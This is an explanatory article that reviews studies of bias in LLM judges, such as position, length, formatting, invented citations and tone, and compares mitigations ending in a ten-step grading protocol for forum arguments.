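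Another reason for caution is that, when Lukassen and colleagues tested emotional tone, differences between items accounted for 90% of the variation in whether LLM judges changed their verdicts. Some rewrites changed almost every judge's verdict, while others changed almost none. The items may have differed in difficulty, or some rewrites may have changed more than the tone.

A safer option is to strip headings, bold text and bullet points with a script, which removes most of the layout cue without changing any words. For tone and hedging, the evaluator could grade both the original and the rewritten version, and have a person read the texts whose grades differ most.

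### Do detailed rubrics help?

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, gave six judges a detailed rubric and asked them to score answers from 1 to 10. Each of 50 questions had one clean answer and eleven versions with an added cue. The versions with cues generally scored lower. GPT-4o's average was 9.12 for clean answers, 8.78 for padded ones and 3.94 for those with a false or irrelevant reference to an authority.

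These results don't show that the rubric made the judges fair. An irrelevant reference adds nothing to an argument, but five points is a large penalty for including one, about the same as for a factual error (9.12 to 4.00). The scores are also hard to reconcile with the method, because the researchers kept an altered answer only if GPT-4o had scored it at least 9, yet the same model later gave the answers with false authorities an average below 4.

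Gao and colleagues also compared the rubric with a minimal prompt. For this they used new answers from copies of Llama 3.1 8B, some trained on clean answers and others on answers with cues. The rubric lowered GPT-4o's average scores by between 0.21 and 0.98 points. The researchers conclude that the penalty for cues stayed stable, but their own averages vary more than that:

| Questions | Clean-trained model's lead, minimal prompt | Clean-trained model's lead, detailed rubric |
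|---|---|---|
| Difficult multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro) | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Open-ended requests | 0.40 | 1.17 |

The two copies of Llama may have differed in answer quality as well as style, so a wider lead could mean that the rubric made the judge better at spotting mistakes.

Rubrics can improve accuracy when they define what a good answer is. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested small Qwen3 models on RewardBench, a set of paired chatbot answers in which one is known to be better. A rubric raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 84.2% to 95.3% on safety questions, but only from 77.1% to 78.5% on reasoning questions. Adding the rubric took about 24% to 34% more computation. Safety policies can specify in advance what a correct refusal looks like, which is harder to do for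 a good argument. A rubric is still worth writing because it specifies which quality to grade, but Tapwal and colleagues' results suggest that listing criteria won't stop padded arguments from winning.

### Warnings and step-by-step reasoning

Kapetanovic and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 earlier scores of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9 for one summary and warned it to ignore them. They also tried asking it to analyze each criterion separately before giving a score.

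| Prompt | Grade with no earlier score | Grade with an earlier score | Shift | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 | none |
| Step-by-step analysis | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 | 18% |
| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 | 6% |

Neither instruction reduced the total shift, and step-by-step analysis increased it. With the ordinary prompt, the new score for this summary rose with the earlier one. The warning stopped that, but the new score still dropped by about half a point whenever an earlier score was present. An evaluator who compared only the results for low and high earlier scores would wrongly conclude that the warning had worked.

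The warning also raised the grade by a quarter of a point when there was nothing to ignore. Grades given with and without a warning are therefore not comparable, so the evaluator should use the same prompt for every text.

Warnings worked better when GPT-4.1 sorted marketing messages. Showing it a wrong earlier label lowered its accuracy by 7.8 percentage points with the ordinary prompt and by 5.5 with step-by-step reasoning. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% with or without the label, although the 95% interval for the difference runs from a loss of 5.0 points to a gain of 4.6. The warning gave less protection on messages that an older classifier had mislabelled, where GPT-4.1 corrected 29.7% of the errors when it didn't see the old label and 22.5% when it did.

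We can't generalize about warnings from a single summary, but they have also failed against belief effects. Zahraei and colleagues found that telling a judge to set its opinions aside sometimes widened the gap.

### Asking the judge to check itself for bias

Yin and colleagues compared a warning with self-critique, in which the judge gives a verdict, analyses whether a named bias influenced it, and then decides again. The table averages their results across Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B. Scores are the share of correct choices, except for position bias, where they are the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the answers swapped places.

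| Cue | Ordinary prompt | Warning | Self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented authority | 67.0% | 82.7% | 77.5% |
| Length | 88.5% | 88.3% | 95.3% |
| Position | 83.7% | 85.3% | 85.9% |
| Claimed majority | 91.3% | 93.9% | 95.5% |
| Emotional tone | 83.8% | 86.0% | 87.2% |
| Confident wording | 94.7% | 97.1% | 97.3% |
| Formatting | 94.7% | 94.1% | 97.1% |

Self-critique raised 20 of the 21 results for individual judges, by 4.6 points on average. Warnings raised 13, lowered 7 by up to 1.8 points and left one unchanged, though Yin and colleagues call the gains consistent. Two thirds of the total gain from warnings came from the authority test. On the other tests, warnings added only 1.3 points on average.

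Differences of a point or so may be noise. The paper reports Claude's position result under self-critique three times, as 91.2%, 91.8% and 92.6%.

Telling the critic which bias to look for often helped. When Yin and colleagues asked Claude only whether "any systematic bias" had influenced it, its accuracy on the length test rose by 0.8 points, compared with 4.6 when they named the bias. For authority, the gains were 2.0 and 5.6 points. The generic question worked about as well as the specific one for position and tone. Whether the first verdict was presented as the critic's own or another model's made almost no difference, so self-preference doesn't seem to be a problem here.

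A warning against invented authorities corrected 62 of Claude's 106 errors, while self-critique corrected 28. Self-critique was less effective because Claude often defended its verdict, calling it unbiased even when it recognised that the citation was fake and the claim false.

The large gain on authority is less encouraging, though, because the test can't distinguish a judge that ignores citations from one that has started penalizing them. The invented citations were always attached to the wrong answer, and the right answer had none, so a judge that rejected anything with a citation would get every item right. In Lukassen and colleagues' experiment, the typical decision model behaved like a judge that penalizes citations. Its accuracy rose from 66% to 81% when an invented citation was on the worse answer, and fell to 41% when it was on the better one.

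This matters for forum arguments, where good comments often cite real sources. Before adopting a warning about citations, an evaluator should add the same cue to both strong and weak arguments. If the warning works as intended, adding the cue will not change any argument's grade.

Yin and colleagues used only tasks where facts or existing preference labels determined the right answer, and they acknowledge that their results may not transfer to more subjective tasks. Self-critique requires extra model calls, which are manageable for a few essays but add up over thousands of posts.

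### Choosing a judge that reasons

Jayarao and colleagues turned Qwen3-4B's reasoning mode on and off and measured how often its verdicts stayed the same when a cue changed.

| Cue | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 83.4% | 91.3% |
| Claimed majority | 86.6% | 91.8% |
| Named author, such as ChatGPT or a human expert | 91.2% | 93.2% |
| Stated demographic identity | 87.8% | 93.2% |
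| Irrelevant remark | 89.2% | 93.8% |
| Padding | 73.9% | 83.5% |

Reasoning also raised accuracy by about 10 points and took 1.5 to 2.5 times the computation. Adding seven worked examples to the prompt took far more computation and raised accuracy by less than half as much. On the hardest chatbot comparisons, however, naming the author changed slightly more verdicts with reasoning than without it. The figures also don't separate the effect of each cue from ordinary noise, so some of the improvement may come from the judge giving more consistent verdicts when a comparison is repeated.

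The evidence for larger models is less clear. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* measured the share of correct verdicts that became wrong after the researchers added a cue. The share was 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 11.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and 12.3% for o4-mini, which the study presents as evidence that reasoning helps. But Kimi K2, which doesn't reason at length, had almost the same share (12.4%), so general capability may explain much of the advantage. Reasoning is a sensible default for grading arguments, but evaluators still have to test it for each cue, since it made one judge's belief bias much worse on debate speeches.

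Models specially trained as judges are not necessarily safer. In the same comparison, the judge models Prometheus, Auto-J and JudgeLM lost between 32% and 42% of their correct verdicts. Accuracy on unaltered pairs is also a poor guide to how safe a judge is. Two reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B were each right about 83% of the time on such pairs, but cues overturned 11.4% of one's correct verdicts and 23.3% of the other's.

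### Training a judge to resist cues

The same researchers tried to remove the bias through training. They took pairs of answers and had GPT-4o write additional bad answers with a cue, such as an invented authority or an assertive tone. They then rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for still choosing the good answer.

Before training, cues overturned 26.9% of the model's correct verdicts. Training on pairs without added cues reduced this to 20.7%, and training with the cues reduced it to 10.8%. On all four general tests of judging, the model trained with cues scored 0.7 to 3.7 points lower than the one trained without them, but higher than before training.

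Part of this apparent robustness may again come from penalizing the cues rather than ignoring them. The trained judge was right on 72.1% of the unaltered pairs but 77.4% of the pairs with cues, and a judge that ignored the cues should do about equally well on both. Most of the test's stylistic cues appear on the bad answer, as they do in the training data, so the judge could have learned to treat them as signs of a bad answer. It might then mark down a careful essay for its citations or headings.

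Training also requires access to the model's weights and suitable hardware, so most people who grade essays with a commercial chatbot can't use it. A cheaper option is to add a separate model that looks for bias in the judge's verdicts. Yin and colleagues tested one called RBD-8B, which its developers had trained on four biases, including position bias. With its feedback, all three judges gave less consistent verdicts when the answers swapped places, and Gemma 4's consistency fell from 83.7% to 60.4%.

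### Cheap judges and panels of judges

A typical LLM judge from 2026 costs 37 times as much as one of the typed decision models that Lukassen and colleagues tested, and takes six times as long. But the decision models are more biased. All eight had a position bias and were swayed by emotional tone. When the researchers rewrote the better answer in an emotional tone, a typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%.

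Such a model can serve as a first filter that passes close calls to a better judge. This catches many swayed verdicts, because most cues mainly flip verdicts the model was unsure of. It doesn't protect a good argument with an angry tone or an invented citation, since these cues flipped confident verdicts too.

Another common suggestion is to have several models vote. This works well if their mistakes are unrelated. Suppose that n equally reliable judges make errors of the same size, and that any two judges' errors have a correlation of ρ. Averaging their grades then reduces the noise as much as

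n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent judges would. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.3, this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.3) = 2.6. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 1 / 0.3 = 3.3.

Real panels of LLM judges can be much weaker than their size suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on questions about whether one sentence follows from or explains another. The panel was worth about 2.3 to 3.1 independent votes, and its majority verdict was no better, or only negligibly better, than that of its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

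Choosing judges from different companies helps somewhat. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models make more similar errors when they share a developer or a base model. But more accurate models also make more similar errors, so a panel of the best models may have little diversity.

The one direct test here on arguments fits this pattern. Combining strong judges of debate speeches did not help, but Sternlicht and colleagues found that combining three weak ones improved their ranking by 5 points.

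Voting is even less useful against a shared bias, because it only cancels errors in different directions. In Soumik's tests, some judges preferred padded answers and others did not, so a mixed panel would dilute that preference. Four of the five judges strongly preferred formatted answers, and a panel of the five would too. A panel may be more useful for flagging arguments on which the judges disagree, so that a person can read them. Unanimous verdicts still need spot checks because the judges may share a bias.

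### Averaging over both orders

For pairwise comparisons, the evaluator can ask the judge twice, swapping the order of the texts, and average the results. If a judge gives Xu's essay a 70% chance of being better when it comes first and 44% when it comes second, the average is 57%. When the judge returns only a winner, the evaluator can count two conflicting verdicts as a tie.

Judging each pair of texts in both orders puts each text in each position equally often, so neither gains an advantage from the order. Lukassen and colleagues found that this doubled the cost of their decision models and changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 points. The 2026 LLM judges in their study hardly reacted to order, so the gain for them would be smaller. Swapping the order does not reduce the effects of other cues, such as padding, because they remain in the text whichever position it is in.

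### Adjusting grades for length and style

When a cue is still in the text, the evaluator can estimate its effect and subtract it. Let M be the judge's grade, H a fair human grade, L the length in hundreds of words and S the number of headings. A regression on texts that people have also graded is

M = a + b × H + c₁ × L + c₂ × S

where c₁ and c₂ are the extra points that the judge gives for length and headings when human grades are equal. The adjusted grade is

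M − c₁ × (L − average L) − c₂ × (S − average S)

Suppose c₁ is 0.2, c₂ is 0.1, and the average post has 400 words and one heading. A post with 600 words, five headings and a grade of 7.4 then gets

7.4 − 0.2 × (6 − 4) − 0.1 × (5 − 1) = 6.6

Removing any relationship between the judge's grades and the cue, without using human grades, also removes real quality if better arguments tend to have more of the cue. Suppose that, in a large set of essays, each additional citation goes with 0.5 points of real quality on average, because careful authors look up more sources. The judge adds a further 0.2 points per citation that the essays don't deserve. A regression without human grades gives a slope of 0.7, so correcting for the whole slope removes the 0.5 points of real quality along with the 0.2 points of bias. The table shows both corrections for three of the essays, where the average number of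 citations is two.

| Essay | Citations | Real quality | Judge's grade | Adjusted without human grades | Adjusted with human grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatima's | 0 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| George's | 2 | 5.5 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Hana's | 4 | 7.0 | 7.8 | 6.4 | 7.4 |

Without human grades, the correction puts Fatima's essay above Hana's, although Hana's is 1.5 points better and the unadjusted grades ranked it first. With human grades, the correction gives Fatima and George the same grade and preserves Hana's lead. All three grades are still 0.4 points too high, which a comparison with the average human grade would reveal.

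Corrections can also go in the wrong direction. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared six LLM judges with human ratings of chatbot answers. All six gave length less weight than people did, so deducting points for length would have moved their grades further from the human ones. On comparisons from Chatbot Arena, the judges also gave bold text more weight than people did.

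This is consistent with the tests in which judges preferred padding, because longer answers in ordinary data often have more content too. People may also overrate length, and a correction based on their ratings would copy that bias, so the ratings should come from careful readers.

### Calibrating against human grades

Maia Polo and colleagues call their method Bridge. It assumes that each text has an underlying human score Zʰ, and that the judge's underlying score is

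Zˡ = β × Zʰ + γ × X

where β is how strongly the judge responds to what people value, X is a feature such as length, and γ is the judge's extra reaction to that feature. The researchers first convert the probabilities that a judge gives to each possible rating into Zˡ. They then use a sample of human ratings to estimate β, γ and the thresholds between one rating and the next. For a new text, they solve the equation for the human score:

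Zʰ = (Zˡ − γ × X) / β

If β is 0.8, γ is 0.5, X is 1 and the judge's score is 1.4, the estimated human score is (1.4 − 0.5) / 0.8 ≈ 1.1.

Maia Polo and colleagues tested a version without features, using 20 to 320 human ratings. On average across the six judges, it predicted human ratings better than the raw verdicts did, and its probabilities were better calibrated. Adding features brought a smaller further improvement.

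However, calibration without features mostly corrects a judge's scale. It can raise a harsh judge's grades or spread out grades that bunch in the middle, but as long as β is positive, it leaves the texts in the same order. In the earlier example of eight essays, the judge added 8 points to the four with a made-up citation. Subtracting the average error of 4 points from every grade would leave those four essays 4 points too high and the others 4 points too low. To remove the bias, the evaluator has to include the citation as a feature.

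A small human sample may not measure such a feature precisely. Suppose half of the texts have the cue, and that the differences between the judge's and the human grades have a standard deviation of 1.2 points within each half. The 95% interval for the cue's effect is then about

± 1.96 × 2 × 1.2 / √n

which is ±0.53 points for 80 human grades and ±0.26 for 320. The paired audit of 200 arguments described earlier gave ±0.17 without any human grading. It therefore makes sense to use counterfactual pairs to measure a cue that can be added or removed, and to save the human grades for the scale and for features such as the conclusion.

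### A protocol for grading forum arguments

None of the studies tested these steps together or on forum posts. In the table, "tested" means an experiment on other material supports the step, and "sensible" means the step follows from how the biases work, but none of the studies tested it directly.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| 1. Decide which quality to grade and write a rubric for it, with a separate score for clarity. | Sensible. Rubrics raised accuracy on some tasks but did not reliably remove bias. |
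| 2. Delete names, dates, votes, reactions, replies and earlier grades. | Tested for earlier scores, where the prompt without them is the baseline. Sensible for karma and the rest. |
| 3. Check important citations separately and replace them with a neutral note. | Sensible. |
| 4. Strip the formatting with a script, but leave the wording alone. | Sensible. |
| 5. Use a capable model with reasoning turned on, and the same prompt in a new session for every post. | Reasoning tested, mainly on small models. The rest is sensible. |
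| 6. If comparing posts in pairs, run both orders and average. | Tested. |
| 7. Ask the judge to check its verdict for any named cue that remains. | Tested on questions with known answers and on chatbot preferences. |
| 8. Have people grade a random sample of blinded posts, and calibrate the judge's grades against theirs. | Tested on chatbot answers. |
| 9. Repeat the audit with each remaining cue on strong and weak posts, to make sure the judge hasn't started to punish it. | Sensible. |
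| 10. Have a person read the close calls and any post whose grade decides something important. | Sensible. |

An evaluator with little time should start with steps 2 and 6, which work whether or not the judge follows instructions.
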